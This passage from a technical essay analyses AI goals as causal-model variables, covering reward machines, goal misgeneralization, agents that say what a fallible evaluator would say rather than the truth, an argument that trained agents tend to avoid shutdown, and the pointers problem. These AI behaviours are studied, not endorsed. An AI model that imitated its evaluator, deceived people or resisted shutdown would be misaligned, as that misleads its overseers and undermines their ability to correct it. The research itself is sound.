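The sequence A, B, C takes the machine from 0 to 1, 2 and then "done". The sequence B, A, C fails at the first sphere. Entering C earns a point in state 2 and nothing in state 0, even if the agent's position and movement are the same. The reward is Markov again if the state includes both the agent's surroundings and the machine's memory. The original sphere game needs a similar record because the points for each sphere depend on earlier visits.

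Researchers still use this repair. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes the memory states as summaries of the task's history, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses them to compare tasks with and without the relevant history in view. However, a machine has a finite number of memory states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of, for example, how often the agent has been somewhere. Ordinary machines also cannot represent rewards that vary by chance, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses.

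In a causal graph, the memory now has a node for each moment, with arrows into it from the previous memory node and the latest event. The goal is attained if the last memory node has the value "done". The goal now appears to be an ordinary variable, although it had seemed to belong to no single moment.

### Changing the record and changing the facts

Independent fixability requires that an experimenter could set the memory node to any value, regardless of the agent's earlier visits. Suppose the agent has visited only C, and the experimenter wants to set the memory to state 2, "A, then B". If being in state 2 means that the agent *has* visited A and then B, setting the memory to that state would contradict the agent's actual visits. The arrows into the node are then definitional links, and the node fails the test.

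If the memory is instead a number stored in the game's program, the experimenter can change it without changing which spheres the agent has visited. The agent will then earn a point the next time it enters C, even though it has not visited A or B.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use interventions like this to speed up learning. After each step, their algorithm keeps the agent's movement fixed and works out what the machine would have done from each of its memory states. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee can then learn how to reach the office when it does have coffee. They prove that the algorithm still converges to an optimal policy in the simplest setting, where it stores a separate value for each combination of states and action. The calculation works because the memory state in their model affects the reward but not how the agent's surroundings change. If carrying coffee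 slowed the agent down, the surroundings would also have to include whether it had coffee, and in some of the imagined steps the memory state would record fetching coffee while the agent had none.

A defender of the memory node could reply that a record can be a real part of the world. Suppose each sphere contains a sensor, the sensors advance a counter on a post, and the game awards points based on the counter's reading. An engineer can turn the counter to 2 while the agent stands still, or unplug a sensor so that a visit isn't counted. Any reading can occur with any history of visits, so the counter passes the test, and it is also a cause of the reward.

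The reply is correct about the counter, but the engineer sets only an instrument's reading. Setting the counter to "done" doesn't mean the agent has visited the spheres, just as pushing a barometer's needle doesn't lower the air pressure. Designers who wanted the visits would still not have them, and any who would be satisfied with the reading had a different goal, one that a single state of the world can satisfy.

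The experimenter could also bring about state 2 by steering the agent to A and then B, by a quick route or a slow one. This changes the facts, but it is an intervention on the visits. The route doesn't affect the reward from later visits, because the machine treats all histories that lead to state 2 alike. In this respect, its memory is a sound causal abstraction of the history. But the route can affect whether the agent finishes, since an agent that takes the slow one may run out of time before it reaches C.

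### Goals about what could have happened

A memory variable can summarize only what has happened. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions that also concern what could have happened, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent must never lose the ability to return, even if it never uses it. They call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical distinction between categorical facts, about what is actually the case, and modal facts, about what is possible or necessary.

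Suppose the agent must visit A, B and C in order without ever becoming unable to return to the start. To reach B, it drops off a ledge. In one landscape a ramp leads back up, and in another there is no way back up. The agent goes on to C without using the ramp, so its trajectory is the same in both landscapes, but it has obeyed the instruction only in the one with the ramp. Any memory variable that depends only on the agent's trajectory has the same value in both, however detailed it is.

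Skalse and Abate represent such a task by a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ), which depends on the state s, the action a and the transition function τ, the rule by which actions lead from one state to another. They prove that in any particular environment some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way as the modal reward. For example, a designer who knows the landscape can list the places with no way back, and a reward machine can treat entering one of them as a failure. But the list for one landscape will be wrong for another, and no ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment unless the task does not really depend on τ. Skalse and Abate add that having to draw up such a list defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let designers specify tasks for environments they do not know in detail.

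In a causal model, τ corresponds to the equations, not to any node's value. If the model has a node for whether the ramp exists, the agent's ability to return is a function of that node and the agent's position. Without that node, the ability to return is a fact about the equations and could be a variable only in a larger model that compares different landscapes.

Skalse and Abate also study two other types of task that Markov rewards generally cannot express, and adding memory solves the problem for one of them. In *risk-sensitive* tasks, the value of an episode is a curved function of its total reward, so a reliable 5 points may be better than an even chance of 11 or nothing. If a variable records the total so far, the final reward can be any function of that total. Skalse and Abate note that the difficulty can disappear in environments that branch like a tree, where only one path leads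 to each state. The running total may need more values than a finite reward machine has, but it still summarizes what happened.

*Multi-objective* tasks combine several rewards, and here memory often does not help. Suppose a robot serves two people, and the designer ranks policies by the expected number of cups that the worse-off person receives. Always giving two cups to the first person scores 0, as does always giving two cups to the second. Tossing a coin at the start to decide who gets both cups scores 1, because each person can expect one. Yet every episode under the coin toss is identical to one under one of the other two policies. If a reward scores episodes, the coin toss must receive the average of the other two policies' rewards, so it cannot beat both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can express such a task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the separate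 rewards. The theorem holds for any set of states, including one enlarged with memory.

They also sketch a different repair for modal tasks. While learning the main task, the agent would learn to estimate how well it could do at a side task, such as returning to the start, and its reward would depend on that estimate. They have not built or tested such an agent. An experimenter could change this estimate, like the other records, without creating a way back.

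### Was following the partner confounded with the right order?

The claim can be restated with nodes that the sphere game really has: the correct order for the episode, the partner's route, the agent's route and the reward. During training, they were related as follows:

- The correct order determined the partner's route, because the game told the partner the order.
- The partner's route influenced the agent's route, because the agent followed.
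- The correct order and the agent's route together determined the reward.

Taken literally, the partner's route and the correct order were not confounded with each other, since one caused the other. What the correct order did confound was the relation between the partner's route and the reward for any particular route of the agent's:

partner's route ← correct order → reward for a given route

Suppose that an agent always goes around five spheres in the order A, B, C, D, E and ignores its partner. Whenever a training partner happens to take the same circuit, the agent's order is certain to be correct. If an experimenter makes the partner take that circuit regardless of the correct order, the agent is right only as often as a guess would be:

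P(A, B, C, D, E is correct | partner takes it) = 1

P(A, B, C, D, E is correct | do(partner takes it)) = 1/12

This has the same structure as the barometer example, with the correct order in place of air pressure and the partner's route in place of the reading. The game's programmers can set every variable separately, because they can choose the order and give the partner any route. The agent was also right to rely on its partner during training, because the correct order was hidden. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes a short proof that an agent could not learn to follow from rewards alone if it could see everything relevant to its reward and stored a separate value for each situation.

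The original wording, that *following the partner* was confounded with *visiting in the right order*, is less accurate. Both phrases describe the agent's whole trajectory, one relative to the partner's route and the other relative to the correct order. When the partner's route is correct, the agent cannot do one without the other. Separating them requires changing the partner's route or the correct order. Shah and colleagues changed the partner's route by using the anti-expert, which still depended on the correct order because it moved so as to avoid it. They also tested a partner that moved at random, so its route did not depend on the correct order at all.

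Confounding explains why following a partner earned points in training, but not why the agent kept following its partner when it was losing points. Training partners were almost never wrong, so the agent had hardly any experience of a partner whose route lost points. As in CoinRun, training lacked the variation needed to determine what the agent would do with an unreliable partner. The agent may have come to pursue following for its own sake, or it may have been using its partner as a guide to the order without having learned when to stop following it.

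Bhoopchand and colleagues also could not tell whether the agent, after its partner left, remembered a path across the ground or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears while keeping the order the same. An agent that had learned the order would go to the spheres' new positions, and one that had learned the path would go to the old ones.

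## Judging computer code: the goal as a utility node

In the sphere game, progress towards the goal became a variable only after someone extended the model to record past visits. Researchers who study AI incentives go further and give the score itself a node. Their graphs, called causal influence diagrams, provide the strongest formal case for treating a goal as part of a causal model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses them to analyse an agent that learns to judge computer code.

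### A graph with a node for the score

The agent reads pieces of code and says whether each one is correct. During training, a human engineer judges the same pieces, and the agent gets a point whenever its answer matches the engineer's verdict. Four variables describe each case:

- Y: whether the code is correct
- E: the verdict of the evaluator, here the engineer
- D: the agent's answer
- U: the agent's score, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise

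Correctness influences the verdict, and the verdict and the answer together determine the score:

Y → E → U ← D

The agent's answer also depends on the code it reads, and so indirectly on Y.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of node in such a diagram. Chance nodes, such as Y and E, describe the environment. Decision nodes, such as D, have no equation until the agent adopts a policy, and the arrows into them show what the agent can observe when it decides. Utility nodes, such as U, hold the scores that an optimal policy maximizes on average, and they have no outgoing arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that many authors also require a utility node to be a deterministic function of its parents. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram is an ordinary causal model, and interventions work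 in the usual way.

Including the score lets researchers work out what an optimal agent will respond to. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university trains a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In the graph, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades, but gender does not affect grades. An optimal predictor may therefore use the school, and so respond to race, but using gender would not improve its score. Hiding the school from the program would stop it responding to race. These conclusions depend on the utility node, because a program with a different score might use the same inputs differently.

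### Setting the score and changing the rule

The intervention do(U = 1) gives the agent a point whatever it answers. Nothing in the graph depends on U, so the intervention does not change the code, the engineer's verdict or the agent's answer. If developers did this throughout training, every answer would score the same, so every policy would be optimal.

Whether anyone can set U independently of D and E depends on what "score" means. If the score is defined as whether the answer matched the verdict, nobody can make U equal 1 while D and E differ. If it is the number in the training log, a programmer can write a 1 there even when they differ. U then passes the test of being independently fixable, but it is only a record, like the counter in the sphere game.

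To change the goal, developers have to replace the rule that computes U, for example by changing "1 if D = E" to "1 if D = Y". Everitt and colleagues call this a soft intervention, meaning one that replaces a variable's function with another function instead of a constant.

Developers cannot use some rules, however. Friedl and colleagues call a variable *latent* for people who cannot observe it directly, and developers cannot make the training score depend directly on a variable that is latent for them. If nobody on the project can see whether the code is correct, the developers cannot use the rule "1 if D = Y". Their intended goal, correct answers, then has no node in the graph. A modeller can write that goal as a function of D and Y, but the utility node contains the score for matching the verdict.

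### Nodes for the rules themselves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds variables that represent the rules. Each ordinary node V gets an extra parent, a *mechanism node* M_V, whose value is the rule that connects V to its other parents. The value of M_U can be "1 if D = E" or "1 if D = Y", for example, and the value of M_D is the agent's policy. Changing the goal is then an ordinary intervention, do(M_U = new rule).

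Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese. Its chances are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

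If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, the two figures swap. Over many trials, the mouse will discover this and change its policy, so the graph has an arrow from M_U to M_D. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse cannot adapt. Kenton and colleagues treat this one-time move as an intervention on the ordinary node, which leaves the mechanism nodes unchanged.

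They call a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A trained network's policy usually no longer changes, so they generally count the network and its training process together as the agent. The arrow from M_U to M_D then represents what would happen if developers retrained the network under another rule, so the objective function still varies only between training runs.

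*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the same device for several agents. In its two-agent example, each agent's policy depends on the rule for its own score and on the other agent's policy, but not directly on the rule for the other agent's score.

Mechanism nodes make the goal, meaning the objective function, something that an experimenter can set and that has effects. The goal can also have causes. Everitt and colleagues considered a program that recommends online posts. They proposed scoring it on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than on actual clicks, so that it would not gain by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such a model to past users' behaviour. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would differ, and so would the scoring rule.

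A variable with causes can be confounded with other variables. Suppose one team trains code-checking agents with strict engineers and difficult code, and another team uses lenient engineers and easy code. The team is a common cause of the scoring rule and the kind of code, so comparing the two teams' agents could give a wrong estimate of the rule's effect. This is literal confounding involving a goal. But people who say that a proxy was confounded with the goal are usually talking about a single agent trained under one rule throughout.

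### What a mechanism node contains depends on the other nodes

In the mouse example, M_U contains more than the mouse's goal. The cheese has no node, so its location is part of the rule that connects the mouse's position to its score, and moving the cheese counts as an intervention on M_U. If the modeller adds a node for the cheese's location, the rule becomes "one point for being where the cheese is", and moving the cheese leaves the rule unchanged. CoinRun could also be modelled either way. In a model with nodes only for the agent's final position and its reward, moving the coin would look like a change of objective function.

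Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables mostly agrees with the philosophers' tests, such as logical independence. They say it must be clear how to measure and set each variable, and they extend this requirement to mechanism nodes. M_U meets it easily if a program computes the score from the verdict and the answer. The mechanism for the verdict, M_E, is harder to set because it consists of whatever leads the engineer to accept or reject code.

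They also warn that the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on which variables a model includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. In a model of all three, their method labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the readings a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out only the correctness of the readings.

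The graph's level of detail can matter just as much, and may determine whether the method finds an agent at all. Adding detail can lead to a wrong conclusion. In one example, a system has a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed graph that treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly imply that the system was not trying to influence its reward. A coarser graph, with one decision node for the whole system, gives the right answer.

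In the code example, Y is a coarse variable. An experimenter can make code incorrect by inserting an obvious bug, which the engineer will notice, or a subtle one, which the engineer will miss. Setting Y to "incorrect" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation with respect to the verdict, just as setting total cholesterol to medium is ambiguous. How often the engineer is right about faulty code depends on the mix of bugs, which an adversary can change.

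### When training cannot tell two goals apart

Friedl and colleagues want to know what an agent will do with code that would fool the engineer. They study this as part of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things that people cannot check. They represent a change of conditions, such as a switch from ordinary to adversarial code, as an intervention σ that alters the probabilities of some variables. S is the set of conditions available for training. They define an agent as a function that gives a policy for every σ, as if the agent were told the new conditions before choosing how to act. The agent is robustly capable if each of these policies is optimal.

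Let V_U(π, σ) be the average score of policy π in conditions σ under the rule U, and let Ũ be some other rule. The paper has three central definitions:

- **Goal-environment ambiguity.** Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two rules have exactly the same optimal policies in all training conditions. In symbols, argmax V_U(π, σ) = argmax V_Ũ(π, σ) for every σ in S.
- **Substantial divergence.** Ũ substantially diverges from U if, in at least one possible σ, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does much worse on U than the best policy for U does: V_U(π̃, σ) ≪ max V_U(π, σ), where π̃ is any optimal policy for Ũ. The definition sets no threshold for "much worse".
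- **Goal misgeneralization.** An agent misgeneralizes if its policies are optimal for U in all training conditions, but in new conditions they are optimal for some other rule Ũ and do much worse on U.

The first definition is stricter than the similar one that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use in the maze experiments. Theirs requires only that every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the goal.

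A lemma connects the three definitions. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training method may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training conditions, then it may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent whose policies are optimal for Ũ in all conditions. In the training conditions, these policies are also optimal for U, because U and Ũ have the same optimal policies there, so training may produce this agent. But because Ũ diverges substantially from U, in some other conditions the agent does much worse on U than it could.

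Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely, and *truthful* if it gives the actual value. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that is not truthful. If an agent is sufficiently capable and observes enough to settle the question, its honest answers are also truthful, so its honest judgements of code are correct. An agent that instead says what the evaluator would say is an *evaluation simulator*.

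The main impossibility theorem has four conditions:

1. The training score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions.
3. The evaluator makes mistakes in some other conditions.
4. The training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training conditions, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

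Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though all the feedback was correct.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes during training, so that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. In that case every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The theorem requires that the optimal policy differs between some conditions, and that the answer does not affect the score through any other variable. If the engineer's mistakes are random, the true answer may still be the best guess about the verdict, and honest answers may still score best.

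The first theorem depends heavily on the condition of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others. Brown and Young, for example, found that their agents' choices generally followed shape more than colour. Such a preference could make an honest agent more likely, or an evaluation simulator, and the theorem gives no probability for either. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers could examine an agent's internal workings and use the results as feedback.

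### An example with adversarial code

Suppose the engineer judges all the training code correctly but misjudges 30 percent of a set of adversarial code. Two agents understand both code and the engineer perfectly. One says whether the code is correct, and the other says what the engineer would say.

| Agent's policy | Correct answers, training code | Answers matching the verdict, training code | Correct answers, adversarial code | Answers matching the verdict, adversarial code |
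|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the code is correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Say what the engineer would say | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Training is ambiguous between the two rules, "1 if D = Y" and "1 if D = E", because both agents get every point under either rule. With the adversarial code, the second agent's rate of correct answers is 30 percentage points below the best possible. Whether this is "much worse" depends on the use. If half of 100 adversarial pieces contain bugs and all of the engineer's mistakes are approvals of faulty code, the second agent approves 30 of the 50 faulty pieces, which would be a serious failure in a program that screens code for a bank.

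Adding adversarial code to the training data would not necessarily help. Suppose it makes up 10 percent of the data and the same engineer judges it, getting 30 percent of it wrong. The agent that gives correct answers now matches the engineer's verdict 97 percent of the time, while the agent that imitates the engineer still matches it every time, so training would favour the imitator. In CoinRun, moving the coin in some training levels made agents more likely to pursue it, because the reward depended on the coin. The reward here depends on the verdict, so more varied code helps only if a better evaluator judges it.

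It is also unclear in this example which rule is the proxy. In the proof, Friedl and colleagues use U for the rule that rewards honest answers and Ũ for the rule that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two give the same scores on the training data, so either can describe the objective. But if the developers' program computes "1 if D = E", the agent that imitates the engineer follows the programmed rule everywhere, while the honest agent departs from it on adversarial code. The imitator has then not misgeneralized relative to the programmed rule. Like the feeding robot of Tien and colleagues, it does what its objective function rewards. It has misgeneralized only relative to the goal the developers intended, which is not the rule in the utility node.

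### Ambiguity without confounding

None of these definitions mentions confounding or a common cause. They compare the optimal policies for two rules, and the comparison comes out the same however the truth and the verdict came to agree. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- The engineer reads the code and notices whether it is correct, so correctness affects the verdict.
- The engineer judges only by the author's reputation. Skilled authors write correct code and have good reputations, so the author's skill is a common cause of correctness and the verdict.
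- The developers discard every piece of code on which the engineer was wrong.

In each case, both agents in the table would get full marks in training, and the lemma would apply if the two rules diverged elsewhere. Only the second case is confounding. The code example is an instance of the first, because the code's correctness, which is the intended target, affects the verdict. Inserting an obvious bug would change the verdict, whereas moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. The association between correctness and the verdict in training is causal, but it weakens when the bugs become subtle.

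Once the specification is fixed, the code's text determines by logic whether the code is correct. Because that link is definitional, a node for the full text and a node for correctness cannot both pass the test of independent fixability. The text therefore cannot be modeled as a common cause of correctness and the engineer's verdict, even though the engineer reads it to reach that verdict.

There is one case of literal confounding in the example, and as in CoinRun, it concerns what an observer can learn about the agent. During training, the answers match the verdicts, which might suggest that the agent is imitating the engineer. But both could simply depend on correctness:

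verdict ← correctness → answer

Intervening on the engineer's standards could help separate these explanations. Suppose someone tells the agent, without retraining it, that the engineer has begun to reject all code that lacks comments. An agent that aims to match the engineer's verdict should start calling uncommented code incorrect, while an agent that aims at correctness should not. The experimenter can use this test to distinguish the two learned goals without setting a "goal" variable in the environment.

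### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define a related idea, the *training-compatible goal set*. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under that function. For CoinRun, the set contains functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

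Goal-environment ambiguity compares all the optimal policies for two rules, whereas the training-compatible set starts from one agent's behaviour. In both, a goal is a function, and two goals are rival candidates if we cannot distinguish them using the training data. Training leaves much of the goal undetermined, because rewards for states the agent never visited do not affect its training score. Rearranging those rewards therefore produces another training-compatible goal.

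Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to argue that agents will tend to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down or go on to states that it can keep revisiting. If shutting down is best under some training-compatible goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives a new goal that fits the training data equally well. Under the new goal, the agent does better by staying on, since it can collect the large reward repeatedly. If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n goals that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in such a family favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 percent if n is 9.

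The argument relies on simplifying assumptions: rewards are never negative, the future is discounted only slightly, and the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state seen in training. To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. This treats the learned goal as a random variable in a model of training runs. The systematic preferences that Brown and Young found are evidence against a uniform draw. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires evidence about which of the compatible goals training tends to produce, not only a count of them.

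### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training conditions. They then ask which decisions an observer can rule out in new conditions.

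In their example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has a certain value, Z = 1, in 40 percent of patients. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half of them do well on treatment 0. The system will now advise patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1 for everyone. Nothing in the training data shows how the other 60 percent would respond to the treatments with that blood pressure, so the share of all patients who would do well could lie anywhere in these ranges:

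treatment 1: between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

treatment 0: between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the training data but differ on which treatment is better. In one, 80 percent of patients do well on treatment 1 and 20 percent on treatment 0. In the other, the figures are 40 and 80 percent. An observer who does not know which model the system has learned cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

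Confounding is part of the explanation here. Unobserved factors, such as a patient's fitness, may influence both blood pressure and health, so patients who already have Z = 1 may differ from those who reach it by taking the drug. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the observer can rule out some of this confounding. Data from experiments that set some of the relevant variables can also narrow it. But if the agent knows only that some unspecified change has occurred in part of the environment, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The confounding is between blood pressure and health, and the system's goal stays the same throughout.

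The paper also considers an agent that has learned a proxy, Y*, in place of the intended outcome, Y. In the medical example, Y* might be the system's own idea of a healthy patient. Suppose that when Y indicates health, Y* also does so with probability at least 0.9. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and that of treatment 0 falls from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer assumes no link between Y and Y*, both figures fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the agent's past behaviour gives no information about its choice. This calculation uses only how closely the proxy and the intended outcome agree. Like the definition of goal-environment ambiguity, it does not depend on why they are related.

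### Who supplies the variables

In all of this work, the modeller has to choose the variables before the analysis begins. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) provides a way to find which utility function best accounts for the agent's behaviour when the function is unknown, but every candidate is a function of variables the modeller has chosen. If those variables are only the agent's answer and the engineer's verdict, no candidate can reward an answer for being true.

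Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. One problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry. A tennis player may want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. Another problem is that all of an agent's possible actions may serve a goal equally well. If a maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, even random movement is optimal for reaching the black hole. Whether the mouse then counts as pursuing it depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

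The objection is strong against the idea that an agent's behaviour reveals one correct description of its goal, but weaker against claims about a stated set of variables. Once a modeller includes both correctness and the verdict, it is a matter of fact which one the agent's answers follow when the two differ. Halpern and Hitchcock made the same point about causal models in general. Testing more finely described goals requires further experiments, such as offering the mouse a different cheese.

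Friedl and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the true model of the environment and the agent's own model contain the same variables. They also assume that each question refers unambiguously to one of these variables. "Is this code correct?" must therefore mean the same thing to the developers and the agent. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the agent's model had no counterpart to the variable in the question.

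## Valuing strangers and ghosts: variables in the designer's model only

Friedl and colleagues could compare scoring rules for the code-checking agent because they assumed that the agent's model and the true model of the environment contain the same variables. Without that assumption, a designer can name a goal that matches no variable in a model of the environment. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that this can happen with human values in general, because they depend on variables in people's own models of the world.

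### Values that depend on unobserved variables

Wentworth represents a person as an idealized agent whose picture of the world is a causal graph. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, treating its own action as an intervention. If X stands for the variables in the graph and u for the utility function, it picks the action a that maximizes:

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Most of these variables are latent. The person's eyes receive only light. The person infers trees, cars and other people from that light, and utility depends mainly on these inferred things, whose true state the person may never learn. For example, someone who pays a company to etch a name on a spacecraft's plaque wants the name to be there, but may have no way to check after the launch.

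People can also value things they never think about. Suppose utility is a sum with one term for each person's happiness:

u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

If a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the rest of the sum. Wentworth suggests that someone can similarly care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever considering that stranger's happiness. But an observer cannot learn from the person's behaviour that they care, because if no available action affects X₁, deleting f(X₁) from the sum would not change any choice.

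People care about how things are, not about their own estimates. Someone who wants others to be happy doesn't just want to believe that they are. But the things people care about belong to their own models, which may be wrong. A person might want ghosts to be happy, for example, even though ghosts don't exist. The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do. Solving it also requires defining "correspond".

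### Ranking pictures and ranking actions

Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn a person's values by showing pictures from possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The system concludes that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

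Some invented numbers show the mistake. Suppose that mass killings occur in 10 percent of the worlds, and that the pictures show graves in half of those worlds and in no others. Then:

P(killings | no graves in the pictures) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.05

P(killings | do(no graves in the pictures)) = 0.10

Pictures without graves are a mildly good sign, but keeping graves out of the pictures does not save anyone. Trying to save people this way is like pushing a barometer's needle to change the weather. The killings cause graves to appear in the pictures, and no third factor is involved, so the error is not confounding.

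The person could instead rank descriptions of the system's possible actions, but they would have to estimate each action's expected utility using their own model. This fails if they cannot work out all the consequences, if their model predicts badly, or if it cannot represent the action. Wentworth's example of the last problem is asking a premodern thinker about genetic engineering. An AI system that plans with the person's model will therefore make that model's mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables on which the person's utility depends.

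### An unobserved variable and a missing one

The stranger and the ghosts present different problems for an experimenter. A model of the environment can include a node for the stranger's happiness even if nobody has observed its value. The intervention do(stranger is happy) then has a meaning, and experiments can separate happiness from its usual signs. For example, researchers could ask volunteers to smile for a camera whatever their mood, improve the circumstances of a randomly chosen half, and check whether an AI system trained to make people happy can tell the difference. They would need some other evidence of mood, such as private interviews, but it is clear what they are trying to vary.

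No such experiment is possible for ghosts. Suppose a family lights incense to please the ghosts of its ancestors. An experimenter could light more incense or persuade the family that the ghosts are content, but these actions set the amount of incense and the family's beliefs, not the ghosts' happiness. No procedure can change the ghosts' happiness while holding everything else fixed, because that variable presupposes that ghosts exist. Its effect on anything else is therefore undefined rather than zero.

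Depression may be an intermediate case. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that people talk about depression as if it were a hidden condition behind a set of symptoms, whereas many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system might model all these problems and their links without a node for depression. The word would still correspond to a function of several variables in the environment, as "total cholesterol" does. Reducing depression would then be an ambiguous manipulation, though not an undefined one, because someone would have to choose whether to start with, say, sleep or isolation, and the choice could affect what happened next.

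### Replies to the ghost problem

Demski argues that learning there are no ghosts, and so no unhappy ghosts, can still leave people unsure what to value if they used ghosts to justify their other values. Suppose a family justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what would please its ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, its members could keep these values and drop the explanation, drop the values too, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, so an AI system could not determine what they wanted just by predicting that reaction correctly.

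A commenter on Demski's post objected that one can contrive such minds, but most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts and would survive the discovery that ghosts do not exist. This seems right about ghosts but is less reassuring about depression, because people who learn that depression is not a single hidden condition still want to be rid of it.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Wentworth's post, suggests how a goal stated in one model could carry over to a better one. People learn, so their original model should be loose enough to accommodate many detailed hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis comes with a map ι from its own states to states of the original model, and the reward for a detailed state s is the original reward r for the state to which it maps:

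reward(s) = r(ι(s))

The map does the same job as τ in the theory of causal abstraction. For depression, it could classify each combination of sleep, mood and energy as depressed or not. It would have to assign ghosts a mood based on something else, such as the amount of incense.

Demski doubts that an AI system should always use the best available translation, since even the best may be poor. Demski proposes that the system instead use models that people themselves judge to track what they care about. For example, a patient may believe that a psychiatrist who has made major discoveries about depression can judge its severity better than the patient can. The psychiatrist's estimates must correlate with the true severity in the patient's model. If they only had to correlate with the patient's own estimates, an AI system could meet the requirement by deceiving the patient. The proposal may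 help a system decide whose judgement to follow, but it does not give experimenters a variable to set. If the "true severity" exists only in the patient's model, nobody can measure the correlation.

Another reply, from a commenter on Wentworth's post, is that an advanced AI system would probably understand what people mean by their words, so people could pick out the right concept by describing it in English. The commenter treats getting the system to care about that concept as a separate problem, since an alien might understand human happiness perfectly after a long conversation and still not care about it.

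Wentworth answered that even if the AI system has a matching concept, people must be able to identify that concept well enough to build a feedback signal that rewards the right thing. Suppose a system learns to maximize how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may interpret the request exactly as the person meant it and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

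The division helps in judging claims of confounding. Whether a goal corresponds to a variable is a separate question from whether an agent learned to pursue it. When language models carry out everyday requests correctly, that is good evidence that they have some counterpart to many everyday concepts. But their understanding does not show which variable determined their scores in training. In the code example, both agents knew which code was correct, but only one reported it.

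### When two modellers must share a variable

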